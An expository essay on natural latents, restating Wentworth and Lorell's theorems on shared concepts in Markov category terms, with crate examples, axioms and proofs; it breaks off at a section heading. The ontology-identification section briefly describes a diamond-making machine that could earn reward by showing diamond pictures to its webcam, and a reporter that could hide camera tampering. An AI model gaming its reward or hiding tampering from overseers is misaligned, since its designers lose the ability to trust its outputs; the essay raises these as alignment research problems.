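# Natural latents and shared abstractions restated in Markov categories

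## When two agents must share a concept

A probabilistic model usually contains two kinds of variables. Some represent what the modeller can observe, such as symptoms, test scores, or the pixels of a photograph. The others are latent variables, or latents, which the modeller adds to explain why the observed variables are related, such as a disease, a general ability, or the object in front of the camera. Two modellers who work from the same data may add different latents, and there is no obvious reason why one modeller's concepts should make sense to the other.

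Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies reasoning and acting systems through idealised mathematical models, have proved theorems about when such latents must nevertheless match. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies a kind of latent that anyone can recover from every rival explanation of the same observations. Its proofs use ordinary probability and the diagrams of Bayesian networks. Markov categories are an axiomatic form of probability in which mathematicians have proved results on conditional independence, sufficient statistics and repeated observations without measure theory. Restating a theorem about shared concepts in terms of Markov categories shows which properties of probability it uses, and whether it needs probability at all.

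### Same predictions, different hidden variables

Suppose two crates come from the same shipment. Each crate's label shows the shipment's letter, S, and the crate's own inspection mark, N1 or N2. The observables, the variables whose joint distribution both agents agree on, are the full labels X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2). If S, N1 and N2 are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, then every pair of labels with matching letters has probability 1/8, and every pair with different letters has probability 0.

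Alice explains these numbers with a latent S, a coin flip that sets the letter on both crates. Each crate then gets its mark from a separate flip. Bob's latent has four equally likely values, one for each label the first crate could carry. In his model, the first crate's label is the latent itself, and the second crate copies the letter and gets a fresh random mark. Each pair of labels with matching letters has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, exactly as in Alice's model, so observing more crates can't distinguish the models. Other latents also give the same predictions. For example, a latent could combine S with a hint about the first crate's mark that is right with probability q. Every q between 1/2 and 1 yields the same predictions, which gives a continuum of models from Alice's with an irrelevant extra coin flip at q = 1/2 to Bob's at q = 1.

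Wentworth and Lorell trace this indeterminacy to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. According to Johannesson's *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (2022), Quine's 1975 thesis is that every scientific theory has a rival that agrees with it on everything empirical, contradicts it elsewhere, and is not just the same theory in other words. The last condition is the hard one, because a contradiction can come from wording alone. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics book, the new text contradicts the old, but Quine granted that an ordinary person would see one theory with two names swapped. Two formulations count as reconcilable if systematically replacing the predicates of one with formulas of the other turns the first into the second. Quine left open whether every theory has a rival that no such replacement can reconcile with it. Johannesson proves that every consistent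 theory does if it has a computable list of axioms and postulates infinitely many theoretical entities. In the classic physics example of empirical equivalence, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Newton's mechanics predicts the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at absolute rest or moves at a constant velocity.

Wentworth and Lorell need only the weaker claim that models with identical predictions can have very different internal structures. The question of translation still arises, as the crates example shows. Bob's four-valued latent is not just a relabelling of S, as 1 − S would be. Dropping the mark from Bob's latent gives Alice's, but Bob's can't be recovered from Alice's because S contains no information about N1. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without knowing which latent the other agent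 uses, that it can be translated into her own.

### Ontology identification

In this literature, an agent's ontology is the set of variables it uses to model the world. Ontology identification is the task of finding the variable in one agent's model that another agent's concept refers to.

The task can be hard even for a concept with a crisp definition. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes a machine meant to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the machine predicts its webcam feed with whatever computer program predicts best. Its designers can interpret the program's output, which matches the feed bit for bit, but they have no general rule for interpreting the rest of the program. Even if the program contained an atomically detailed model of the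 world, they would not know how to get the number of diamonds out of it. Rewarding the machine when diamonds appear in the feed would not solve the problem, since it could earn that reward by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem using two probabilistic models. One belongs to a predictor trained to forecast the video from a vault that holds a diamond. For the sake of argument, they assume it uses inference in a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which each depends on a few others. The human who watches the video also has a Bayesian network. Both networks contain the video, but the human's also has a variable for "the diamond is in the vault", which the predictor's may lack. Christiano and colleagues reserve the term ontology identification for this case, where the two models correspond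 in some way but it is hard to say how.

Training on labelled examples does not determine the correspondence. A system that learns to answer questions about the vault might translate the predictor's variables into human terms, or it might compute what a human would conclude from the video. The two policies give the same answers wherever humans label correctly, but different answers when a thief tampers with the camera too well for anyone to notice. Christiano and colleagues worried most about mismatches in which the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones, though they were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

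Much everyday agreement counts against this worry. Wentworth and Lorell point out that infants learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the candidate meanings before hearing it, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise. This suggests that convergence is common, but predicting which concepts will converge requires a theorem with stated conditions.

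### The conditions in ordinary probability

The setup has two agents and at least two observables. The agents agree on the joint distribution of X1 and X2, though they may disagree about other things. They also agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. Finally, each agent's latent must account for the whole dependence between the observables. Writing Λ for the latent, this last requirement is that for all values x1, x2 and λ

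P(X1 = x1, X2 = x2 | Λ = λ) = P(X1 = x1 | Λ = λ) · P(X2 = x2 | Λ = λ).

A latent is a *mediator* if, once its value is known, learning one observable does not further help predict the other. With more than two observables, all of them must be independent given the latent.

A *redundant latent* (Wentworth and Lorell write "redund") is a latent Λ that an agent can compute from each observable alone, so Λ = f1(X1) and Λ = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant.

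In the crates example, S is natural. Given the letter, only N1 and N2 remain of the two labels, and they are independent. Anyone can also read the letter off either crate. The two halves of the definition constrain a latent in opposite ways, which is easiest to see from latents that satisfy only one of them.

| Latent | Mediator? | Redundant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | yes | yes |
| X1, the whole first label | yes | no, the second crate does not reveal N1 |
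| S with an idle coin | yes | no, neither crate reveals the coin |
| a constant | no, the letters still match | yes |
| a copy of S that is wrong one time in ten | no | no |

X1 mediates trivially, since X2 cannot help an agent who already knows X1 to predict it. But X1 is not redundant. It includes the mark N1, which appears on only one crate, and someone who sees only the other crate can do no better than guess it. A constant is redundant, because anyone can compute it from anything, but it does not mediate. Given only a constant, the letter on the first crate still predicts the letter on the second perfectly. The faulty copy fails to mediate because it leaves some of the shared information unexplained. When the copy reads 0, both letters are 0 with probability 0.9, whereas independence would require 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

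All of this depends on how the agents have agreed to divide the symbols into observables. Suppose we regroup the same four symbols so that one observable holds both letters, (S, S), and the other holds both marks, (N1, N2). These observables are independent, so a constant now mediates between them and is therefore a natural latent. S is no longer redundant, because the marks do not reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture observables as separated in space or time, but their mathematics does not require this or specify how to choose the division.

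Their standard physical example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. The observables are the microscopic states of well-separated chunks of gas, and the latent is the temperature. Each chunk has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the chunks' microscopic states are independent, or very nearly independent. Nobody measures the microscopic state of a gas, so "observable" here refers only to a role in the model.

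### What the theorems guarantee

The first main claim is that a natural latent is a function of every other mediator. If Alice's latent is natural over X1 and X2, and Bob uses any latent that explains the dependence between X1 and X2, then some function turns the value of Bob's latent into the value of Alice's. Bob might be a future physicist with an unfamiliar theory, provided the theory agrees with Alice's about the two observables and its latents account for the dependence between them. In the crate example, any such latent must determine the letter. Bob's four-valued latent does, and so does each latent in the family with the hint.

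Two natural latents over the same observables are therefore each a function of the other. They may label their values differently, as S and 1 − S do, but they don't differ in any other way that matters to either agent.

The second claim is that only natural latents have this guarantee. Suppose Alice takes X1 as her latent. If Bob also uses X1, or the pair (X1, X2), she can recover hers from his. If he uses X2, which mediates just as well, she cannot recover N1. Alice can recover her latent from any mediator Bob could choose only if hers is redundant as well as a mediator.

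The word "only" depends on the rule that Alice's own latent must mediate. Without that rule, a constant would be a counterexample, since it is a function of any variable. So would a coarse summary such as "S is a vowel", if S ran from A to Z. That summary would be redundant and recoverable from every mediator, but it would not explain why the letters match. Some concepts therefore translate reliably without being natural latents. The natural latent is the one reliably translatable concept that explains all the dependence between the observables.

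Redundancy requires an actual function, which is a strong condition. Wentworth and Lorell allowed latents with some remaining randomness in an earlier paper, but in the forum version of *Natural Latents* they call that approach's guarantees much less satisfying conceptually.

A natural latent does not always exist. If the printer gets the second crate's letter wrong one time in ten, the labels still depend on each other, but every combination of labels is now possible, so the only quantity that each crate determines with certainty is a constant, which does not mediate. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. Few real systems meet this condition exactly, so it matters that the theorems also have approximate versions, with errors measured in bits.

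For ontology identification, the theorem shows that a translation exists for some concepts, which agreement on predictions does not guarantee. It does not find the translation. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also leaves a gap in the case that concerned Christiano and colleagues. An exact natural latent is a function of each observable. If the only observables are stretches of video, and a perfectly faked picture can hide the diamond's disappearance, then the diamond is not a natural latent over them. To apply the theorem to the diamond, one would have to choose other observables, such as the physical states of two regions of the vault, and the human and the machine would have to agree on the distribution of those observables.

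### What the theorems rest on

The definitions above are easy to state for crates, where every variable has a few values, but they take more care in other cases, such as Wentworth and Lorell's example of a coin whose bias may be any number between 0 and 1. Each single bias has probability zero, so we can't condition on it by dividing one probability by another, and the usual remedy is measure theory. Which of the claims depend on measure theory, and which only appear to because probability is normally written in it?

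Calling Alice's latent a function of Bob's also assumes, less obviously, that both latents belong to a single joint distribution, but each agent's model covers only the observables and that agent's own latent. For example, if each latent consists of the letter S and a coin flip unrelated to everything else in that agent's model, neither model determines whether the two coins agree.

nLab's *Markov category*, an entry in a wiki for category theory, describes Markov categories as categories whose arrows behave like random functions, with a graphical notation of string diagrams. People working on natural latents have already looked in this direction. After Wentworth and Lorell's *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023) had set out rules for reasoning with network diagrams, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether there was a type of category whose axioms would yield them.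 Lorxus, a mathematician who posts under that name, replied that most of the rules make good sense in such a setting and that one of them, on joint independence, follows as a quick lemma. Others, among them a rule for splicing two networks together, Lorxus expected to have to assume.

So we can ask which axioms each claim uses and where else those axioms hold. They may hold even without probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob know only which labels are possible, not how likely each one is. The two crates still share a letter, and once the letter is fixed, any mark possible on one crate can occur with any mark possible on the other. Must Bob's explanation still contain Alice's?

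## Markov categories: probability stated by axioms

A random function takes an input and returns an output that may depend on chance. Examples include a medical test and a printer that sometimes gets a letter wrong. Measure theory defines random functions using sets, measurable subsets, and the probabilities assigned to those subsets. The definition of a Markov category specifies only how random functions combine, one after another or side by side, and how to copy and discard their values.

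### Boxes and wires

A category consists of objects, arrows that lead from one object to another, and a rule for joining arrows end to end. Joining f: X → Y to g: Y → Z gives an arrow g∘f: X → Z. Joining three arrows gives the same result whichever pair we join first, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow joined to it unchanged.

In the category FinStoch, the objects are finite sets and the arrows are tables of probabilities. An arrow f: X → Y lists the probability f(y|x) of each output y given each input x, so the numbers for any one input add up to 1. Suppose a printer copies a letter, 0 or 1, from a template with these probabilities:

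| | Template 0 | Template 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prints 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Prints 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Joining arrows in FinStoch means multiplying their tables as matrices:

(g∘f)(z|x) = Σ_y g(z|y) f(y|x).

If someone uses the print as the template for a second print, an original 0 comes out as 0 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83. An original 1 comes out as 0 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34.

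Arrows can also run side by side. Any two objects X and Y have a product X ⊗ Y, which in FinStoch is the set of pairs, and f ⊗ g applies f to the first part of a pair and g to the second, with independent randomness:

(f ⊗ g)(x, y|a, b) = f(x|a) g(y|b).

Two printers given a 0 and a 1 both print correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

A Markov category also has a unit object I, which carries no information. In FinStoch it is a set with one element. An arrow from I to X needs no real input, so it amounts to a probability distribution on X, and we call it a *state*. If m is the state that gives each letter probability 1/2, then f∘m is the distribution of a single print, which is 0 with probability 0.55 and 1 with probability 0.45.

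The remaining ingredients are two special arrows for each object. *Copy*, from X to X ⊗ X, turns x into the pair (x, x). *Discard*, from X to I, throws x away. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, defines a *Markov category* as a category with sequential and parallel composition in which these arrows obey a few equations:

- Copying a value and discarding either copy leaves the value as it was.
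- Swapping the two copies makes no difference, and neither does the choice of which copy to copy again.
- To copy or discard a pair, we copy or discard each part.
- Running any arrow and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input.

In FinStoch, the last equation is the rule that the probabilities for each input add up to 1.

Mathematicians usually draw these combinations as string diagrams, which we read from bottom to top. Each wire carries a value and each box is an arrow. A dot where a wire splits is a copy, and a wire that ends in a dot is a discard. A box with no wire entering it is a state. Here is a diagram for two prints from one template:

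```
  X1      X2
   |       |
  [f]     [f]
   |       |
   +---•---+
       |
      [m]
```

In words, draw a letter from m, copy it, and print each copy separately. To turn the diagram into a formula, we give each wire a variable, use the same variable on every branch of a dot, multiply the boxes together, and sum over the variables that do not reach the top:

ψ(x1, x2) = Σ_s m(s) f(x1|s) f(x2|s).

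Both prints are 0 with probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.425, and they differ with probability 0.25. Fritz also uses such formulas in Markov categories whose arrows are not tables. In those categories, Σ is shorthand for joining wires and need not mean addition.

We will use three larger categories. The objects of Stoch are the measurable spaces, and its arrows are Markov kernels, the random functions of measure theory, which we join by integrating instead of summing. BorelStoch restricts Stoch to standard Borel spaces, a well-behaved class that includes finite sets, the real line and the space of infinite sequences of real numbers. In Gauss, an arrow multiplies a list of real numbers by a matrix and adds normally distributed noise. The definition also covers arrows that record only which outputs are possible, as in the version of the crates puzzle without probabilities.

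### Functions, negligible differences and conditioning

Suppose we slide the printer below the dot in the diagram, so that it prints once and we photocopy the result. The two copies now never differ, and both are 0 with probability 0.55. An arrow is *deterministic* if sliding it past a copy makes no difference:

copy∘f = (f ⊗ f)∘copy.

In FinStoch, this equation requires f(y|x) f(y′|x) to equal f(y|x) when y = y′ and 0 otherwise. Setting y′ = y gives f(y|x)² = f(y|x), so every entry is 0 or 1 and f is an ordinary function. A fair coin does not satisfy the equation, because tossing it once and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2, while tossing it twice gives each of the four possible pairs with probability 1/4.

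In Gauss, an arrow is deterministic exactly when it adds no random noise. In BorelStoch, the deterministic arrows are the measurable functions. But Stoch contains deterministic states that do not correspond to any point. One example is defined on an uncountable set in which only countable subsets and their complements are measurable. It gives the countable subsets probability 0 and their complements probability 1. The state is deterministic because every event has probability 0 or 1, yet each single point has probability 0. "Deterministic" therefore replaces "is a function of" exactly in FinStoch and BorelStoch, but only approximately in Stoch.

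Two functions can also differ only on inputs that never occur. Given a state m on X, arrows f and g from X to Y are *almost surely equal* if we get the same joint state whichever of them we apply to one copy of a value drawn from m while keeping the other copy. In FinStoch this means that

m(x) f(y|x) = m(x) g(y|x) for all x and y,

so f and g agree wherever m(x) is positive. For the two crates, "read the letter on the first label" and "read the letter on the second" are different functions of the pair of labels. They differ only on pairs with mismatched letters, which have probability 0, so they are almost surely equal. The retained copy is essential to the definition. Turning over a fair coin and leaving it alone both result in a fair coin, but only the coin we left alone always matches a record of the original toss. The definition also works when m is an arrow with an input of its own.

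In Stoch, a map can move every point of a space and still be almost surely equal to the identity under the categorical definition. Fritz cites an example of this due to Fremlin. The categorical definition agrees with the usual pointwise one when countably many measurable sets generate all the others.

*Conditionals* let us produce two outputs one at a time. A Markov category has conditionals if every arrow f: A → X ⊗ Y can be split into its marginal on X and a second arrow that produces Y from X and A:

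f(x, y|a) = f(x|a) f_X(y|x, a).

Here f(x|a) is f with Y discarded, and f_X is the conditional, which we find by division in FinStoch. For example, if the first of the two prints is 0, the second is also 0 with probability 0.425/0.55, or about 0.77. Where f(x|a) is 0, the conditional can take any probabilities that add up to 1, so conditionals are not unique. However, any two conditionals of the same state are almost surely equal. Fritz proves that conditionals can be unique only in a category where any two arrows with the same start and end are equal, and such a category can't distinguish between probability distributions on the same object.

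In Gauss, conditioning is linear regression. The conditional multiplies X by a matrix computed from the covariances and adds the noise that X does not explain. Bogachev and Malofeev proved that BorelStoch also has conditionals. The difficult part was showing that the conditional distribution can be chosen to depend measurably on the extra input a. Conditionals don't always exist in Stoch, because some joint distributions on badly behaved spaces cannot be split this way.

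### Positivity and causality

Conditionals are a strong requirement, and some arguments need much less. Two weaker axioms limit how information can flow between variables.

Suppose f takes a shipment's letter and attaches a random inspection mark, and g reads the letter off the finished label. The label is random, but g∘f returns the original letter with certainty. *Positivity* is the axiom that whenever g∘f is deterministic, the intermediate result and the final result are independent given the input:

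f(y|x) g(z|y) = f(y|x) (g∘f)(z|x).

Once we know the original letter, seeing the whole label tells us nothing more about what g will read.

*Dilations and Information Flow Axioms in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2023) proves that positivity is equivalent to a simpler condition, that any deterministic output of an arrow is independent of its other outputs given the input. This condition holds in FinStoch because probabilities are not negative. If the first output is certainly x0, then for any other x the probabilities of the pairs (x, e) add up to 0, so each of them is 0. If negative probabilities were allowed, a table with rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2) would have a certain first output, since the rows add up to 1 and 0, but its outputs would not be independent. Positivity also implies that every arrow with an inverse is deterministic.

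*Causality* concerns two arrows h1 and h2 that are almost surely equal on the values that p: A → X produces. Suppose we enlarge p to an arrow π that also outputs another variable E, perhaps one that came earlier and influenced X. The axiom requires h1 and h2 to remain indistinguishable when we observe E as well. In FinStoch notation, if

p(x|a) h1(y|x) = p(x|a) h2(y|x) for all a, x and y,

then

π(x, e|a) h1(y|x) = π(x, e|a) h2(y|x) for all a, x, e and y.

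This rules out a difference that appears only when someone adds another variable to the model. It holds in FinStoch because p(x|a) is the sum of π(x, e|a) over all e, so where p(x|a) is 0, every term is 0. Some authors instead call the equation about discarding outputs "causality", but that equation is already part of the definition of a Markov category.

Conditionals imply causality, and causality implies positivity. To see the first implication, suppose f produces W from A and g then produces X from W. With conditionals, we can instead generate X from A first and then draw W from its conditional distribution given X and A. If applying h1 or h2 to X gives the same joint distribution of X and the output, the joint distributions remain equal when we add W this way.

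Fritz and Gonda's group proved that causality implies positivity. Suppose g∘f is deterministic and we run it twice on copies of the same input. The two final results are equal, so reporting the first result and reporting the second are almost surely equal operations. By causality, they remain so when we also observe the intermediate value from the first run. The first result was produced from that intermediate value, while the second comes from a separate run and is independent of it given the input. Pairing the intermediate value with either result therefore gives the same distribution, as positivity requires.

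Neither implication can be reversed. Stoch is causal but lacks conditionals. To show that positivity does not imply causality, Fritz and colleagues had to build a category whose "probabilities" are ideals, which are certain sets of numbers from a ring of complex integers.

### Distribution objects and infinite products

The remaining axioms require certain objects to exist. To treat a coin's unknown bias as a variable, we need an object whose values are the possible distributions of a toss. If X is the object of toss outcomes, this new object is called a *distribution object* for X and written PX. It comes with a sampling arrow from PX to X, which draws a value from a distribution. For every arrow f: A → X, there must be exactly one deterministic arrow f♯: A → PX that gives f when followed by sampling, so a random function to X amounts to an ordinary function that returns a distribution on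 X. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2020), in *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability*, call a category *representable* if every object has a distribution object.

BorelStoch is representable, and if X is the set of outcomes of a coin flip, PX is the interval [0, 1]. FinStoch is not representable, because a coin has infinitely many possible biases and PX would have to be a finite set. Gauss isn't representable either. Its sampling arrow would add noise with the same covariance for every input, so it could not produce both a narrow and a wide bell curve.

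Stoch is representable, despite its strange deterministic states. For any event S in X, the function that takes a distribution on X to the probability it gives S is real-valued, so a deterministic state on PX fixes that probability exactly. Together these probabilities form a distribution on X, and the state on PX returns this distribution with certainty.

Some proofs also require *almost-sure compatibility*, which says that if f and g are almost surely equal, then their distribution-valued versions f♯ and g♯ are too. The converse always holds, because sampling from f♯ and g♯ recovers f and g. The condition holds in both BorelStoch and Stoch. It holds in Stoch because whether a distribution belongs to a given measurable set depends on the probabilities of only countably many events, and a countable union of probability-0 events has probability 0.

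A *Kolmogorov product* is an object that represents infinitely many variables together. It is meant to make a distribution on an infinite sequence of observations X1, X2, and so on equivalent to a consistent set of distributions on all finite groups of those observations. Chen, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *The Aldous-Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability*, state this for arrows with any input. Each consistent family of arrows into the finite products must come from exactly one arrow into the infinite product. The arrows that pick out finitely many variables must be deterministic, and all of this must still hold when we place another object alongside.

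BorelStoch has Kolmogorov products of countably many objects, by a theorem of Kolmogorov. FinStoch lacks them because no finite set can represent all the outcomes of infinitely many coin tosses, and Gauss lacks them for a similar reason. Stoch lacks them because Kolmogorov's theorem can fail for badly behaved spaces. For example, there are sets A1 ⊃ A2 ⊃ … inside [0, 1] whose intersection is empty, although each one meets every measurable subset of positive length. For every n, we can consistently describe n equal, uniformly distributed variables with values in A1, …, An respectively. But an infinite sequence of such variables cannot exist, because their common value would have to lie in all the sets.

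### Which axioms hold where

| Axiom | FinStoch | BorelStoch | Stoch | Gauss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditionals | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Causality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Positivity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Distribution objects, with almost-sure compatibility | no | yes | yes | no |
| Countable Kolmogorov products | no | yes | no | no |

The table shows that conditionals don't guarantee distribution objects or Kolmogorov products, since FinStoch and Gauss have conditionals but neither of the others. Distribution objects don't guarantee conditionals, since Stoch has distribution objects but lacks conditionals. They don't even guarantee causality, since the category built from ideals is representable but not causal.

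BorelStoch satisfies every axiom in the table, but it has Kolmogorov products only for countably many variables. Fritz and Rischel had asked for an interesting causal category with products of every size, and Moss and Staton (2026) found one in *A causal Markov category with Kolmogorov products*. Its objects are Stone spaces, which are limits of finite sets. One example is the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. In a random function from sequences to sequences, the probability of any event that depends on finitely many output digits may depend on only finitely many input digits. This excludes a coin whose bias is the number with the entire input sequence as its binary digits, even though the bias varies continuously with the input.

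This example shows that causality and large Kolmogorov products are compatible, but not that either can hold without the other. FinStoch already shows that causality does not imply Kolmogorov products. In the same paper, Moss and Staton prove a more general theorem that every Markov category is contained in one with all Kolmogorov products. If we start from tables with negative probabilities, positivity still fails in the larger category, and therefore so does causality. Kolmogorov products thus imply neither positivity nor causality.

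### The case for axioms, and the cost of checking them

Treating random functions as arrows goes back at least to William Lawvere, who considered the category Stoch in 1962. Peter Golubtsov later defined categories of "information transformers", which differ only slightly from Markov categories, and gave an early definition of conditional distributions in them. Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs arrived at the present axioms under the name "affine CD-categories", where CD stands for copy and discard, and introduced the definition of almost-sure equality. Fritz coined the name "Markov category", added the positivity and causality axioms, and proved several classical theorems about sufficient statistics from axioms of this kind.

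Fritz calls this approach synthetic, by analogy with geometry. Descartes' analytic geometry represents points by coordinates and proves theorems by calculation, whereas Euclid's synthetic geometry starts from axioms about points and lines without specifying what they are. Fritz compares working directly with measure theory to programming in machine code. A proof from axioms is often shorter, and it applies wherever the axioms hold. Most of Fritz's results use only some of the axioms, so they also hold in categories that don't satisfy the rest. Working with only some of Euclid's axioms similarly led to hyperbolic geometry. Fritz expects some technical details of the present definitions to change.

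One objection is that this only moves the measure theory, since someone still has to prove that BorelStoch has conditionals. Chen and colleagues concede that their method "certainly" does not circumvent measure theory, because checking the axioms requires it. They cite the existence of conditionals as a deep result that needs powerful measure-theoretic tools.

Chen and colleagues claim that their proof is clearer and applies more widely. Their theorem concerns an infinite table of random variables whose joint distribution stays the same when we permute finitely many rows or columns. Diagrams replace long integral calculations and show which variables depend on which. The proof uses conditionals, countable Kolmogorov products and the Cauchy–Schwarz axiom, a further condition on almost-sure equality, so it also covers two classes of measurable spaces larger than the standard Borel ones. It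 yields some versions of the theorem that, as far as Chen and colleagues know, are new even for standard Borel spaces.

The objection is stronger for some axioms than for others. The proof that BorelStoch has conditionals depends on a deep theorem, but Fritz verifies positivity in Stoch in a few lines, using little more than the fact that a non-negative function with integral 0 is 0 almost everywhere. The proof of causality in Stoch is similarly short. A theorem about shared latents that needs only positivity or causality therefore holds for all measurable spaces and requires very little measure theory. A theorem that needs conditionals depends on the deep theorem and does not extend to Stoch without further argument.

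## Mediation and redundancy as conditional independence and determinism

Each agent's model is a single state over both observables and that agent's latent. To apply the axioms to natural latents, we have to express mediation and redundancy as properties of this state. No published work appears to do this, so the translation below and the results we derive from it are a new combination of published definitions and lemmas, most of them from Fritz.

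### Separate arrows from a copied value

A state ψ on X ⊗ W ⊗ Y displays the *conditional independence* X ⊥ Y | W if we can produce it by drawing W, copying it, and applying separate arrows f: W → X and g: W → Y to the copies:

```
   X     W     Y
   |     |     |
  [f]    |    [g]
   |     |     |
   +-----•-----+
         |
        [φ]
```

As a formula,

ψ(x, w, y) = φ(w) f(x|w) g(y|w).

Discarding Y gives ψ(x, w) = φ(w) f(x|w), so f must be a conditional of X given W, and likewise g must be a conditional of Y given W. The definition makes sense in a category that lacks some conditionals, but ψ can satisfy it only if these two exist.

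In FinStoch this is the textbook definition. In Stoch, Fritz finds that it matches a definition by Dawid and Studený, which also requires f and g. Probabilists more often use a definition based on conditional expectations, which exist even when no suitable arrow does. Fritz could not see how to derive that definition from the axioms.

Wentworth and Lorell draw mediation as the network X1 ← Λ → X2, which stands for the formula above with Λ in place of W. A latent Λ is a mediator exactly when the agent's state displays the conditional independence X1 ⊥ X2 | Λ. In Alice's model of the crates, φ is a coin toss for the letter S, and f and g each attach a fresh mark to that letter.

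For more than two observables, Chen and colleagues require one arrow from W to each observable, all applied to copies of the same value. Their definition also covers infinitely many observables if the Kolmogorov product exists. Requiring independence only for each pair would not be enough, because two fair coin tosses and a record of whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two determine the third.

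### The semigraphoid laws

Some conditional independences imply others. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz introduced four such rules, the *semigraphoid laws*:

- *Symmetry*: if X ⊥ Y | W, then Y ⊥ X | W. If Y doesn't help predict X, then X doesn't help predict Y.
- *Decomposition*: if X1, X2 ⊥ Y | W, then X1 ⊥ Y | W. If Y doesn't help predict a pair, it doesn't help predict either member.
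- *Contraction*: if X ⊥ Z | W and X ⊥ Y | W, Z, then X ⊥ Y, Z | W. If Z doesn't help predict X, and Y doesn't help once we know Z, then Y and Z together don't help.
- *Weak union*: if X1, X2 ⊥ Y | W, then X1 ⊥ Y | W, X2. If Y doesn't help predict a pair, it still doesn't help after we learn one member.

Fritz proves the first three in every Markov category by building the arrows they require, which only takes discarding outputs and joining arrows we already have. Weak union needs conditionals, because its assumption provides an arrow that produces X1 and X2 together from W, and its conclusion requires one that produces X1 from W and X2.

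In Stoch, weak union can fail even when W and Y are constants. A constant Y is independent of any pair X1, X2. Weak union would then imply that some arrow from X2 to X1 reproduces their joint distribution, but Stoch doesn't always contain one.

Not every implication between conditional independences that holds in ordinary probability follows from these laws. Studený found one that doesn't, and Fritz leaves open whether it holds for the categorical definition.

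### Redundancy and the repeated variable

Wentworth and Lorell write Y ← X → Y to express that Y is a function of X. The diagram means that X mediates between Y and itself. In categorical terms, we copy the Y output of a state ψ on X ⊗ Y and require the two copies to be independent given X. We can show in three steps that this is equivalent to determinism.

1. By the definition of conditional independence, there are a state m on X and arrows f and g from X to Y with

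   ψ(x, y) [y = y′] = m(x) f(y|x) g(y′|x),

   where [y = y′] is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise.

2. Discarding y′ gives ψ(x, y) = m(x) f(y|x), and discarding y gives the same equation for g. Both arrows are therefore conditionals of Y given X. Conditionals of the same state are almost surely equal, so we can replace g by f.

3. Substituting these results into the first equation gives

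   m(x) f(y|x) [y = y′] = m(x) f(y|x) f(y′|x).

   On the left we run f once and copy the output. On the right we run f twice on a copied input.

The last equation is the definition of a deterministic arrow, except that it applies only to inputs that m can produce. Fritz calls such an arrow *almost surely deterministic*. The steps are reversible, so the two conditions are equivalent. The argument uses only the definition of a Markov category.

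In the crates example, the arrow from the first label to the letter is deterministic, but the arrow from the first label to the second crate's mark is not, because it involves a coin toss.

A latent Λ is therefore redundant when both conditionals, X1 → Λ and X2 → Λ, exist and are almost surely deterministic. In FinStoch and BorelStoch, an almost surely deterministic arrow is almost surely equal to an ordinary function, so this condition matches Wentworth and Lorell's description of a redundant latent as f1(X1) = f2(X2). In Stoch, almost sure determinism means only that each event has conditional probability 0 or 1 for almost every input. The exceptional inputs can differ between events, so there may be no single function that gives the value of Λ.

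*The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022) gives an example with a similar derivation. In its diagram, one box produces Z1 and Z2 together, a further variable depends only on Z1, and another depends only on Z2. A state in which the first of these further variables is always a copy of Z2, and the second is always a copy of Z1, fits the diagram if and only if Z1 and Z2 almost surely determine each other.

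### When an observable fails to mediate

The claim that only natural latents are recoverable from every mediator relies on Bob being free to use X1 itself as his latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that X1 "trivially mediates" between X1 and X2. The categorical definition requires an arrow from X1 to itself, which is the identity, and an arrow from X1 to X2. The second arrow has to reproduce the joint distribution of X1 and X2, so it is a conditional, which may not exist in Stoch.

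In a standard counterexample, X1 is a number drawn uniformly from [0, 1], with the usual Borel sets as its events. X2 is the same number, but its events also include a set A and everything A generates together with the Borel sets. We choose A so that both A and its complement meet every Borel set of positive length, and give A probability 1/2, independently of the Borel events. An arrow from X1 to X2 with the right joint distribution would have to return its input x for almost every x, so it would give A probability 1 when x is in A and 0 otherwise. This probability must depend measurably on x, but A is not measurable in X1, even if we ignore sets of length 0. The arrow therefore doesn't exist, and X1 is not a mediator. X2 is a mediator, because every event of X1 is also an event of X2, and so the identity map gives an arrow from X2 to X1.

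The "only" claim fails in this example. Suppose Alice uses X2 as her latent. Given the value of any mediator, the two observables are independent and equal, so that value must determine both. Every mediator therefore determines Alice's latent. But her latent is not redundant, because there is no suitable arrow from X1 to it.

We can restore the claim in this example by defining conditional independence through conditional expectations. X1 then mediates, and Alice can't recover her latent from it because X1 doesn't determine whether the number lies in A. With the categorical definition, the step that Wentworth and Lorell call trivial requires that a conditional exists. They don't state this assumption, which always holds for variables with finitely many values.

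### Latents with randomness left over

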